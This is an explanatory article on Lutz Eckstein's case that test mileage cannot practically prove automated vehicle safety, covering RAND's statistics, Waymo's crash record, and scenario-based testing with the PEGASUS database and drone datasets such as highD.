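# Lutz Eckstein on why distance-based testing cannot prove automated vehicle safety

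## What Eckstein argues, and where

Lutz Eckstein is a German automotive engineer who directs the Institute for Automotive Engineering (ika) at RWTH Aachen University. He and his colleagues argue that it is impractical to show that an automated vehicle is safe before release by driving it far enough. Serious crashes are rare even among human drivers, so a test fleet would have to drive an enormous distance before a low crash count meant much, and it would have to start again whenever the vehicle's functions changed. They propose collecting the situations that matter from real traffic and testing the vehicle in them, first in simulation, then on test tracks and roads.

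The dispute is about sign-off, the decision that a vehicle is safe enough to be sold or put into service. Distance-based testing supports that decision by counting crashes over a distance driven in ordinary traffic. In scenario-based testing, engineers choose the traffic situations instead of waiting for them to occur on the road.

### Why the human driver matters to the test

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a car has driver assistance systems that may steer, brake and keep a distance from the car in front, but the driver remains responsible and must keep watching. From Level 3 upwards, the car has an automated driving system, which does the whole driving task without a human watching the road, at least under set conditions. A Level 3 system can still ask the person in the driver's seat to take over. A Level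 4 system has to reach a safe stop without that help, and a Level 5 system would drive anywhere a person could. Below Level 5, every automated system has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. A system that works only on motorways in dry weather has a narrow operational design domain.

Carmakers used to approve driver assistance systems mostly by driving enough test kilometres to show that they were mature, according to *Database Approach for the Sign-Off Process of Highly Automated Vehicles*, a 2017 conference paper by Pütz, Zlocki, Eckstein and colleagues. This was reasonable because a driver was always supervising. If a cruise control failed to recognise a stationary lorry, for example, the driver would brake. Test drives therefore only had to show that the system usually worked and that a driver could cope when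 it didn't, not how often the car would crash without a driver's intervention.

At Level 3 the driver may be reading when a critical situation arises. Pütz and colleagues point out that some of these situations leave less time than a person needs to take back control, so the system has to resolve them on its own. If it fails, the driver cannot step in to prevent a crash. The safety evidence also has to cover events so rare that a test driver might never meet one, so a test distance that was ample for an assistance system is weak evidence that a Level 3 system can handle them.

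### From carmaker to institute

Before Eckstein took up this question, he worked in the car industry, which relied on test mileage. According to ika's page about him, *Univ.-Prof. Dr.-Ing. Lutz Eckstein*, he tested vehicle dynamics at Mercedes-Benz from 1999 to 2001 and then managed active safety and driver assistance there until 2004. From 2005 to 2009 he ran BMW's work on human factors and the interface between driver and car. He has directed ika since 2010 and has been president of the VDI, the German engineers' association, since January 2023.

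Eckstein remained interested in drivers after he moved to Aachen. He told the Belgian broadcaster BRF that one could call the institute's driving simulator a kind of time machine. It contains a real car, and the plan was for about fifty volunteers a week to try new drive and control concepts, partly to find out whether ordinary people would accept them. As VDI president, he also speaks on subjects other than vehicles. In November 2026, *VDI-Präsident Eckstein* (Eder, 2026) reported his call for more trust in research.

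### The argument from 2013 to 2019

The method seems to have come before the objection to mileage. In May 2013, at a vehicle safety conference in Seoul, Eckstein and Zlocki (2013) presented *Safety Potential of ADAS*. It dealt with advanced driver assistance systems, so the subject was still cars with an attentive driver. Adrian Zlocki, who worked at the Aachen research company fka, is Eckstein's most frequent co-author on these questions. According to a later account by Pütz and colleagues, the 2013 paper compared the available test methods by validity and cost, both of which increase from traffic simulation to driving simulators, test tracks and field tests in real traffic. It also outlined a cycle in which recorded traffic situations supply the tests and later test drives supply new recordings. This is an argument for efficiency, since it reserves the expensive methods for questions the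 cheaper ones cannot settle.

In 2014 Eckstein and Zlocki turned to automated driving. *Challenges on the way towards Automated Driving* (Zlocki, Fahrenkrog and colleagues, 2014), which Eckstein co-wrote, discussed the problem of testing systems that relieve the driver in monotonous or demanding situations such as congested traffic. That October, their Aachen Colloquium paper *Automated Driving* (Eckstein and Zlocki, 2014) sorted the open research questions into technical, human, legal, economic and societal ones.

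Sign-off then became more prominent, appearing in the title of Zlocki and Eckstein's May 2015 talk, *Evaluation and Sign-off Methodology for Automated Vehicles based on Relevant Driving Situations*. In *Comprehensive Concept for a Systematic Evaluation of Automated Driving* (2016), they asked how to evaluate effectiveness, acceptance, controllability and functional safety (protection against the effects of faults) together. Their method starts very early in a vehicle's development, so it cannot rely on crash counts from a finished vehicle. Such counts also don't measure whether people accept the system.

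The 2017 paper came out of PEGASUS, a federally funded project in which German carmakers and researchers worked on a sign-off procedure that all of them could accept. Pütz and colleagues revisited the questions from 2014 and found progress on several of them. The technology was maturing. Good interface design could prevent mode confusion, in which a driver loses track of whether the person or the car is driving. A 2014 amendment to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic had permitted automated systems that the driver can switch off. Automated driving still needed public acceptance, and these advances still had to be written into technical standards. They concluded that validation had become the "dominating challenge", ahead of showing that the technology worked.

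Eckstein also presented the subject to a lay audience. On 9 November 2018, Zlocki, Rösener and Eckstein (2018) gave the lecture *Wie sicher ist das Automatische Fahren?* ("How safe is automated driving?") at the university's science night. By 2019 his group was putting the objection in economic terms, arguing that crashes are so far apart that driving the distance needed to validate an automated driving system is not economically feasible.

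### The premises of the 2017 paper

Pütz and colleagues make their case against mileage in only a few sentences of the 2017 paper, beginning with the distance required. They put it at "240 million kilometers or even more", a figure they cite from Hermann Winner and Walther Wachenfeld, two other German engineers. They add that the number depends on the yardstick, for instance whether one starts from the average distance between accidents with injuries or between fatal accidents, which are rarer and therefore raise the requirement. Estimates in the billions come from others, such as the American research institute RAND, and this paper gives no grounds for attributing them to Eckstein.

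Even the lower number, 240 million kilometres, is far more than researchers have recorded with instrumented cars. EuroFOT was one of Europe's first large field operational tests, in which equipped vehicles record data while driving in normal traffic. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018), another paper Eckstein co-wrote, reports that around 1,200 drivers collected more than 35 million kilometres of data in EuroFOT. A single sign-off would need almost seven such trials.

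This problem gets worse if, as Pütz and colleagues write, a functional change would require repeating the whole procedure. They give no argument for this, but one is easy to supply. A crash count describes the vehicle that drove the distance, so once engineers alter how that vehicle brakes or changes lanes, the count no longer describes the current vehicle. A manufacturer could reply that a small change leaves most of the evidence valid. That may well be true, but the manufacturer would have to show which situations the change affects, and that requires some analysis of scenarios in addition to mileage.

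The remaining premise supports the alternative. Recorded traffic can be reused because the recording need not involve an automated vehicle. Everyday driving, earlier field tests and accident databases all contain situations that an automated system will have to handle, and a record of how other cars behaved stays valid when the system under test changes. Pütz and colleagues expect a shared database of such situations to spare companies from paying separately for the same data and to let them judge their systems by common criteria, which should also help public trust.

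The first two premises, if true, rule out mileage as a practical proof before release, but they don't show that scenarios are enough. Pütz and colleagues recognize this. They write that sign-off depends strongly on showing that the tests cover every relevant situation, and they think it more reasonable to build that demonstration into the method than to attempt it through "the sheer size of the driven test mileage". They also accept that old recordings will not contain everything. Automation brings new hazards, such as mode confusion, and traffic itself will change as automated vehicles become common, so someone has to keep the database up to date. The existing data is still useful as a starting point, but how useful depends on how much automated traffic differs from the traffic already recorded.

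### How strong the claim is

The strength of the claim varies between papers and sometimes within one. In 2017 the complaint was that existing methods did not suit the complexity of the systems and would be inefficient in cost and time. Krajewski and colleagues repeated this almost word for word a year later and called scenario-based testing, the intended replacement, "promising". In the abstract of *scenario.center* (2024), Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein write that pure on-road testing "seems inefficient" for complex traffic, but in the introduction they call safety validation through testing in real-world traffic "not feasible". The reason they give is the openness of urban traffic, which means that nobody can list in advance everything that might happen on a city street.

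The most recent version of the argument, from May 2026, appears in *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture*, which lists Eckstein as last author. Geller, Becker and colleagues (2026) write that random field tests need "extremely large driving distances" to reach statistical significance. They recommend simulation because it is cheap, repeatable and easy to automate. They also call real-world and test-track driving essential, and describe simulation as often the first stage, followed by tests of selected cases on real roads.

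Together, the papers argue that distance-based testing takes too much money and time to be practical before a vehicle's release. They do not prove that it fails in principle, and the claim is better for that, since a company with enough cars and years could drive the distance. But the company would have to do so before earning anything from the vehicle and without changing its functions in the meantime, which no software developer would willingly accept. A fleet in service accumulates kilometres at almost no extra cost, but only after the vehicle has been approved.

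### Eckstein in his own words

All of these papers have several authors, and Eckstein is usually listed last, so none of the sentences quoted so far can safely be attributed to him alone. He speaks for himself in an interview from the parts supplier ZF, in which he and the psychologist Maximilian Schwalm answered questions about people and machines in traffic. Autocar Pro published it as *The question of how the driver (in an autonomous car) gains confidence*.

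He does not mention test kilometres in his answers there. He says that human perception is very good after thousands of years of evolution, and that cameras fall short of it, especially at long distances. He adds that people combine what they see with knowledge and experience to predict how a situation will develop, and calls this "precisely the problem that technology is fighting against." He proposes sharing experience between vehicles, so that a car approaching a dangerous junction can use what other cars have learned there.

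This fits the case for scenario-based testing, though he does not draw the connection. If prediction is the weak point, the informative tests are those in which another road user does something an experienced driver would have anticipated, and long stretches of uneventful motorway contain few of them. His remedy also worsens the problem of repeat testing, because a car that keeps taking in knowledge from other cars will always differ somewhat from the car that covered the test distance.

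Eckstein also worries that a driver who believes he has spotted a danger may suddenly grab the wheel and make things worse. He therefore wants a display that shows what the car is about to do, and steering without a mechanical link, so that the system can control how much of the driver's input it follows. An automated car with a person at the wheel needs to be tested together with its driver, and a driving simulator with volunteers can do this long before any fleet is on the road.

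Asked about Level 5, Eckstein expected the first automated transport for people and goods between 2020 and 2025, "but only in restricted areas". He thought an ordinary car that anyone can buy and that works everywhere was still a long way off. His forecast held up better in the United States and China than in Europe. *Simulationsbasierte Absicherung und Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung von automatisierten Fahrzeugen*, a November 2025 presentation from the German Aerospace Center (Fischer, Hartmann and Bahn, 2025), described commercial Level 4 services as progressing in those two countries, with Waymo and Baidu as examples, and Europe as still largely testing. In 2017, Pütz and colleagues expected market-ready products "within a short time frame". Europe's delay fits their view that validation was the real obstacle, but it would fit about as well if the technology had been less mature than its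 demonstrations suggested.

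## Why the required test distance is so large

Eckstein's group took its figure for the test distance from other engineers. The derivation is only a few lines long, and most later disputes are about its assumptions.

### A test in which nobody dies

The easiest case for the manufacturer is a test with no deaths. If the vehicle's death rate per mile is R, its chance of completing one mile without a death is 1 − R. If the rate is constant and each mile is independent of the others, its chance of completing n miles without a death is (1 − R)^n.

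A dangerous car can get through a short test by luck, so the test has to be long enough to make such luck improbable. Suppose R is the highest acceptable death rate. Testers who want 95% confidence (C = 0.95) choose n so that a car at that limit has only a 5% chance of finishing without a death:

(1 − R)^n = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − R) = ln(1 − C). When R is tiny, ln(1 − R) is practically equal to −R, which leaves

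n = −ln(1 − C) / R

At 95% confidence, the numerator is almost exactly 3, so the car has to drive about three times the average distance between deaths.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, supplies the usual human benchmark. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, while Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles. That is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 92 million miles. Three times that distance is 275 million miles, about 440 million kilometres. (Kalra and Paddock write the formula with R for reliability, meaning 1 minus the failure rate, but the result is the same.)

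The required distance depends a good deal on the confidence level. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% when it tests components, and at that level 64 million miles would be enough. But a car exactly at the limit would then pass half the time.

### RAND's three questions

Real cars will have crashes, so Kalra and Paddock treat the death-free distance as a lower bound. They also ask how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate to within 20%, and how far it must drive to show that it is 20% better than human drivers. To convert the distances into years, they assume 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, or about 22 million miles a year.

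| What the test counts | No failures, so the rate is at most the human one | The failure rate to within 20% | A rate 20% better than the human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

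All the figures assume 95% confidence. Measuring the death rate takes far more miles than a test without failures because a count of rare events varies by chance, typically by about its square root. To measure the rate to within 20%, testers have to observe 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers.

The two figures cited for the 20% improvement, 5 billion and 11 billion miles, come from the same RAND report. The smaller figure limits only the risk of approving a car that is no better than a human driver. Over 5 billion miles, a car that is 20% safer would cause about 43 deaths on average, against 54 for human drivers, which is just low enough to pass. If chance adds a few deaths, the car fails, so it passes only half the time. Raising its chance of passing to 80% takes 11 billion miles, the figure in RAND's summary table. The abstract of the journal version,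 *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), gives only the overall range, from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles.

The upper end of that range is the distance needed to detect small improvements. To show that a car is 5% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive 215 billion miles, which would take nearly 10,000 years. Kalra and Paddock point out that even this estimate is optimistic, because they treat the human death rate as fixed and known. The rate has fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and it may keep falling while the test fleet is still driving.

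Testing for injuries and crashes requires far shorter distances than testing for deaths. A few million miles without an injury would support a claim about injuries, and a company can drive that far before release. The required distance becomes impractical mainly when a test must measure deaths or detect small differences in safety.

### From 240 million to six billion kilometres

A car as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of passing the death-free test. Wachenfeld and Winner (2015), in *Die Freigabe des autonomen Fahrens*, calculate that a car would have to be about 4.3 times as safe as human drivers to have a 50% chance.

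They therefore consider a test that allows some fatal accidents, for example up to five. If the test distance is a little over ten times the average distance human drivers cover between fatal accidents, a car no safer than human drivers would pass only about one time in twenty. A car about twice as safe would pass about half the time. Choosing this distance assumes that the car is about twice as safe as human drivers and that the manufacturer accepts even odds of failing.

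In 2012 Germany had 3,375 fatal accidents over 709 billion kilometres, or one every 210 million kilometres. The test would have to cover ten times that distance, or 2.1 billion kilometres. German motorways are safer, with 662 million kilometres between fatal accidents, so a car that drives only on motorways would need a test of 6.62 billion kilometres. Wachenfeld and Winner note the irony that easier driving requires a longer test. This is a problem for carmakers, many of whom would like to start with motorways.

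The motorway figure is more than 180 times the 36 million test kilometres that Mercedes-Benz drove before it released one generation of its E-Class.

The 240 million kilometres that Pütz and colleagues quote must rest on a less strict criterion. On German roads as a whole, even the test of driving without a death would take about 630 million kilometres at 95% confidence. Divided by the factor of ten, 240 million kilometres gives one event every 24 million kilometres, which is far too frequent for fatal accidents and closer to the rate expected for accidents with injuries. The two figures are compatible, but they are answers to different questions, and a reader can't tell which from the number of kilometres alone.

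### What RAND concludes from the same arithmetic

RAND and Eckstein's group agree that test driving alone cannot prove automated vehicles safe, and Kalra and Paddock's list of alternatives includes simulation and scenario testing. They differ over what these alternatives can achieve. Eckstein's group wants a better sign-off, based on evidence good enough to justify release. Kalra and Paddock doubt that any method can establish safety with certainty before the public uses the cars. They recommend pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability. They also recommend what they call adaptive regulation, which plans from the outset for scheduled safety reviews and for changes to the requirements as evidence comes in. On this view, Eckstein's method could supply the evidence for sign-off, but the decision would be provisional and safety reviews would continue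 after release.

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves, also at RAND, modelled 500 possible futures to compare early release with waiting. Early release saved more lives over the long term in every future they examined. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures. In the first, cars 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist on near-perfection, so the cars don't arrive until 2040, and they save 580,000 lives.

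The case for early release depends heavily on the premise that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. Kalra also conceded that a public backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry, and thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. By RAND's own 2016 formula, demonstrating a 10% improvement in the death rate would take about 51 billion miles, so nobody could verify before release that a car had met the threshold in the first scenario. RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted method for telling when a car had reached a given level of safety. The case for early release therefore also depends on solving the sign-off problem that Eckstein is working on.

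### Counting what the developer already knows

The death-free formula uses no information about a car except how far it has driven, but developers know more than that before road testing begins. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu, Strigini and colleagues, 2019) repeats RAND's calculation with this earlier knowledge included. Its method is Bayesian: it starts from a degree of belief about the car's safety and updates it with the test results.

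They suppose that the developer aimed to make the car a hundred times safer than a human driver and, before any road test, has some confidence of having succeeded. That confidence doesn't determine how likely each possible death rate is, so they choose the least favourable assumption consistent with it. For a test without deaths, this leaves two possibilities to consider, that the car only just meets its goal or that it is slightly worse than a human driver.

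A developer who is 90% confident before testing starts at odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, or 95% confidence. Driving without a death has to improve the odds by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. A developer who is 10% confident starts at 1 to 9, needs a factor of 171, and has to drive 476 million miles. One who starts at even odds needs about 273 million miles, almost exactly RAND's distance.

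Strong prior evidence can cut the test by three quarters, from over twelve years to about three for RAND's hypothetical fleet. This reduction disappears if people die during the test. After 43 deaths, the number expected in RAND's 5-billion-mile test, the 90% confident developer would need 79 billion miles to claim a death rate 20% below the human one. A standard Bayesian calculation that starts with all rates equally likely gives 6.4 billion miles for the same claim, so most of the 79 billion is needed because the method is deliberately conservative.

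The result depends on how well the 90% can be justified. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest checking how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of dangerous faults. They also point to simulated driving without failures, and to simple safety subsystems that can stop the car without machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. But automated cars have few predecessors with a long record, and the 2019 paper calls justifying sufficiently strong prior beliefs "an unsolved problem".

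This reply weakens RAND's number more than Eckstein's position. It shows that mileage can be combined with other evidence, and that good evidence from other sources reduces the mileage needed. Scenario-based testing is an obvious candidate for providing that evidence. Even then, 69 million miles is more than three times the distance recorded in euroFOT, the large European field trial.

### Cars that change during the count

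All these calculations assume a constant death rate, but the rate could change as developers update their software and move into new cities. Zhao and colleagues partly defend the assumption by arguing that if a simple safety subsystem prevents most serious crashes, the overall rate might stay roughly steady while the software around it changes. They call this a first approximation, since new software also changes the errors that the subsystem has to catch. Their 2020 paper then treats the rates before and after a change as two linked unknowns, so old mileage counts towards the new version only as far as the assessor can justify the link.

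Another approach is to extrapolate from the intervals between past failures, using reliability growth models. Zhao and colleagues fitted such models to 51 months of data from the robotaxi company Waymo, covering 528 disengagements, in which a human driver took over from the system. After correcting the models for bias, they put the median distance to the next disengagement at 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for approving a car, because the latest update may have broken the trend, and this would not show in the model until a failure occurs.

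In a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, Derek Jones, who writes on software engineering, criticized RAND's statistics for assuming a fleet of only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND was asking how to justify mass operation, and a fleet of 100,000 already is mass operation. He compared the problem to certifying an airliner, where regulators can see in retrospect that most types have had few accidents but must decide whether a new type will be an exception. Strigini agreed that the assumption of constancy is normally wrong, but he still finds the calculation useful because a claim that fails under ideal conditions will certainly fail under real ones.

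Another objection is that a test of driving ought to count fatal crashes rather than deaths, because one crash can kill several people. The 2015 figures give 1.03 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so the test would require 291 million miles without a death, slightly more than RAND's figure.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, argues that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. He says a better method typically requires only millions of miles, although Sweden, with its very safe roads, would still need 1.9 billion. His criticism of the normal distribution is fair in general, but RAND did not use that distribution to calculate the 275 million miles, and its 20% comparison involves dozens of deaths, enough for the approximation to work tolerably well. Applied to RAND's benchmark with no deaths, Young's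 method would need about 211 million miles, which is less than a quarter below RAND's figure.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles in five American metropolitan areas without a human driver, about as far as RAND's shortest test for deaths requires. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have had over the same distance on comparable streets.

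The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77, or roughly 180 crashes instead of an expected 1,020 or so. Chance might shift the larger number by some tens, but not by 841, the difference between the two. The comparison does involve judgement, because Waymo raises the human figure to allow for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, also found a lower crash rate. It counted 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), that is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

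At RAND's national rate, however, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles. The true figure for these streets may differ, since the national rate includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles, but it is unlikely to be large. If three deaths are expected, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a one-in-five chance of causing one or none. Had there been no deaths, Waymo would have just about reached RAND's 95% threshold. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

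Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together, and reports 95% fewer such crashes than expected, about 3 instead of 58. This is good reason to expect fewer deaths as well, but it isn't proof, because whatever prevents serious injuries may not prevent deaths in the same proportion. A rare software fault at high speed, for example, might break that link. The record also applies only to certain roads. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban streets that Waymo has mapped in advance, and the human benchmark excludes freeways.

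Waymo collected these miles in service, after deciding that the cars were safe enough to carry passengers. It makes that decision separately for each software release, based on a safety case (a structured argument with supporting evidence), and later uses the crash record to check whether the process works. The 271 million miles were therefore driven by a series of software versions. They are evidence that Waymo's approval process has worked so far, but only indirect evidence about the next version it approves.

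## How recorded traffic becomes a set of tests

Eckstein's institute developed its method for turning recorded traffic into tests during PEGASUS, a joint project of German carmakers and researchers. PEGASUS dealt with a Level 3 system on motorways. Motorways are a fairly easy place to start because they have no crossroads and almost no pedestrians.

### What goes into the database

Pütz and colleagues call the 2013 cycle of recordings and tests the "circle of relevant situations" and put a database at its centre. The situations in the database come from field operational tests, ordinary traffic and accident records. They also come from driving simulators, because recordings of manual driving contain no examples of mode confusion or other risks that automation creates.

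An accident record is small and covers only the crash and the moments before it, sometimes in rough outline. A field test produces huge files of camera and laser data, mostly of uneventful driving, so software has to find the few useful seconds. Engineers need both kinds of data because accident records alone can't show how often the same situation ended harmlessly.

The recording car need not be automated. Its sensors measure other vehicles relative to the car itself, for example 30 metres ahead and 20 km/h slower. If the car under test brakes earlier than the recording car did, these measurements no longer apply. Pütz and colleagues therefore convert them into absolute paths along the road, so that the tested car can behave differently and change the outcome.

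### Seven steps from recording to test

PEGASUS describes situations at several levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car cuts in ahead". A logical scenario gives each parameter a range or distribution, and a concrete scenario fixes every parameter so that engineers can run it. These levels are still in use, although *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) adds an "abstract" level between functional and logical.

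Suppose a car with sensors is driving at 120 km/h in the left lane of a motorway. Another car, travelling at 100 km/h in the right lane, moves into the left lane 30 metres ahead of it. The table shows how the 2017 processing chain handles this cut-in. The numbers in the last column are invented for illustration.

| Step | What enters | What leaves | The cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Convert | Raw data in the owner's format | Data with common signal names, structure and coordinates | Speeds of 120 and 100 km/h, gap of 30 m |
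| 2. Index and check | Converted data | Indexed data in a valid format, with access rights | An entry for the whole drive |
| 3. Derive signals | Measured signals | Measured and calculated signals | Time headway 0.9 s, time to collision 5.4 s |
| 4. Classify | All signals | The likelihood of each scenario type at each moment | "Cut-in" rises to 95% as the car crosses the line |
| 5. Extract | The drive and its likelihoods | Short snippets with summary indicators | Eight seconds of driving and the smallest gap |
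| 6. Group | Snippets from all sources | Logical scenarios with parameter distributions | One of 2,000 cut-ins, with gaps from 5 to 80 m |
| 7. Specify | Logical scenarios and the system's intended use | Test specifications | Tested car at 120 km/h, other car at 90 km/h, gap of 20 m |

Time headway is how long the car behind would take to cover the gap at its current speed. Time to collision is how long the two cars would take to collide if neither changed speed.

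The project partners developed the algorithms together so that they would agree on what counts as a cut-in and how to measure it. Accident records and simulator studies may already consist of short snippets, but they also go through the classification step so that all the data has the same form. The result is smaller than the original data but more informative, because the logical scenario shows how cut-ins vary from one snippet to the next.

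The test in the last row takes its values from the range of recorded cut-ins instead of copying the recording. These values leave a time to collision of only 2.4 seconds. The tested car can avoid the other car by slowing at about 1.7 metres per second squared if it brakes at once, or about 3 if it takes a second to react. Engineers can repeat this test after every software change.

### Exposure, severity and controllability

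In the last step, Pütz and colleagues add information on exposure, severity and controllability, three terms from functional safety. Exposure is how often a situation occurs, severity is how badly it could injure people, and controllability is how well a person could prevent the harm. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) expresses exposure as the expected number of occurrences per hour of driving, which engineers can estimate from recorded traffic.

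Although a Level 3 system can't count on the driver to step in, Pütz and colleagues keep controllability as a reference so engineers can compare the system's performance with what a human driver would have managed.

The choice of tests depends on all three, because choosing by exposure alone would mostly produce gentle cut-ins that any system can handle, and choosing by severity alone might produce extremely rare events that add little to the overall risk.

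### The challenger and the collision

Software can only recognise a cut-in if someone has defined what counts as one. A clustering algorithm can also sort the recordings into types without such definitions, but it can only find situations that are in the data, and it is hard to show that every relevant situation has its own cluster. In 2019 Eckstein's group published a framework for PEGASUS that starts from possible collisions instead.

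The framework uses a model with six layers to describe a scenario:

1. the road, including its lanes and bends
2. fixed equipment such as signs and barriers
3. temporary changes such as roadworks
4. vehicles, people and other movable objects
5. the weather and other conditions in the surroundings
6. digital information, such as map data and messages between vehicles

Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues (2020), in *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, left out the digital layer because it hardly appeared in the literature they reviewed. The layers affect one another. Rain, for example, belongs to the fifth layer but makes the road in the first layer slippery, so a cut-in is harder to handle on a wet bend than on a dry one.

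The subject vehicle is the car under test. The framework assumes that it is driving straight ahead at a constant speed. The challenger is the object the subject vehicle would collide with if it did not react. It is usually another vehicle, though it can be a piece of lost cargo, and it need not be at fault.

A base scenario is defined by which side of the subject vehicle the collision would affect (front, rear or side) and where the challenger starts. A front collision can develop from three starting positions. A challenger ahead in the same lane is a slower or braking vehicle. One ahead in the next lane cuts in, as in the example. One beside or behind the subject vehicle has to pass it before cutting in.

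Accident researchers also classify crashes by type, so engineers can use accident statistics to judge how common and how serious a base scenario is. The framework does not cover crashes without a second object, such as a car skidding off the road. It also needs to be extended to cover lane changes by the automated car itself.

Other vehicles may matter without being challengers. An action constraint is an object that blocks an escape route, such as a lorry alongside that prevents the subject vehicle from swerving. A dynamic occlusion is an object that hides the challenger until late. The framework determines occlusion by simple lines of sight, although radar may still detect the hidden car through reflections.

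A causal chain begins with another object that makes the challenger act. If a lorry in the right lane brakes, the car behind it may swerve left into the subject vehicle's path. Including the lorry can make the test easier, because a system that notices it braking can slow down before the car moves. In his interview, Eckstein described this anticipation as a human strength that technology struggles to match. The test has to include the lorry to check whether a system can anticipate in this way.

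### Filming motorways from a drone

The method depends on recordings of people driving normally. Krajewski and colleagues point out that visible sensors on a test car may change how others drive around it, and that drivers may mistake roadside sensors for speed cameras. They therefore flew a camera drone beside motorways around Cologne in 2017 and 2018, high enough that drivers would hardly see it.

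The resulting dataset, highD, contains 16.5 hours of video from six sites, and each recording covers about 420 metres of road. A neural network found the vehicles in each frame, and other software joined the detections into paths, with an average position error below 3 centimetres in each direction. Because the drone films every vehicle in view at once, this short period of video recorded 110,000 vehicles and 45,000 kilometres of driving.

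A vehicle in highD typically stays in view for only 13.6 seconds, long enough for a cut-in but often too short to show what led to it. Of more than 11,000 lane changes, only 5,600 are complete. From these, Krajewski and colleagues extracted 850 cut-ins from the right. They recorded only in sunny, windless weather between 8 am and 5 pm, so the dataset cannot show how people cut in at night or in heavy rain.

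*The ConScenD Dataset* (Tenbrock, König and colleagues, 2021) turned real cut-ins from highD into simulation scenarios for a United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping systems. The regulation required a cut-in test but let manufacturers and testing bodies choose the speeds and distances. It applied only up to 60 km/h, so Tenbrock and colleagues kept only the 136 cut-ins in which the following car was driving at no more than 70 km/h. In eight of these, the gap was less than 5 metres when the manoeuvre began. The most common time headway was between one and two seconds.

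Nine parameters describe each cut-in, including the speeds, the gap and the distance covered during the lane change. Five seconds of driving added before the cut-in give the tested system time to start working. In a sample of ten cut-ins, the simulated paths looked similar to the real ones but tended to be slightly gentler. The typical sideways deviation across all the cut-ins was 0.40 metres. This error is small, but it could make the test a little easier than the original.

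The lack of extreme events is a bigger problem. In the scenarios where the car ahead brakes, the hardest braking was 3.3 metres per second squared, while the regulation specifies 6. Harder braking occurs in highD, but mostly at higher speeds. The data contain no crashes. Recordings of this size are good for setting realistic values for common situations, but engineers still have to add the dangerous ones from accident records or their own knowledge.

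Drone recording has since spread to other roads and research groups. *SinD 2.0* (2026), for example, applies it to intersections with traffic lights in several cities.

### From motorways to city streets

PEGASUS concentrated on situations that threaten to end in a crash. In *Evidenzorientierte Ableitung von sicherheitsrelevanten Grundszenarien für die Fahrdomäne Bundesautobahn*, a study for the German road research institute BASt, Weber, Eckstein and colleagues (2022) extended the catalogue to ordinary motorway driving. They divide driving into simple building blocks. Overtaking, for example, consists of passing another vehicle while changing lanes to the left, driving freely or behind another car, and changing back. The description also includes ten complicating factors, such as poor grip, bends and restricted visibility.

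When Weber and colleagues applied this scheme to highD, their software found more than 600,000 base scenarios. Most were states, such as following another car, or interactions, such as passing one. The software can therefore label ordinary traffic in detail, but the count does not measure how many dangerous situations the recordings contain.

City traffic requires more types of scenario. Schuldes and colleagues built scenario.center, a database that covers intersections as well as motorways. They tested it on inD, a drone dataset with 13,499 paths of road users at four German intersections, and their software found 59,253 base scenarios. They checked 150 by hand and found no errors. By the rule used for tests without deaths, that result is still consistent with an error rate of up to 2% at 95% confidence, or nearly 1,200 wrong labels.

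The scenario.center database can replay a recording exactly, but the other road users then don't react to the tested car. If the tested car brakes where the original driver didn't, the car behind may run into it, even though a real driver would have slowed down. The database also offers a replay in which a driver model takes over when such a conflict arises, and it can generate new scenarios from the recorded distributions. In a demonstration, Schuldes and colleagues used the database to test a simple cruise control, which left less time to collision than the recorded drivers did.

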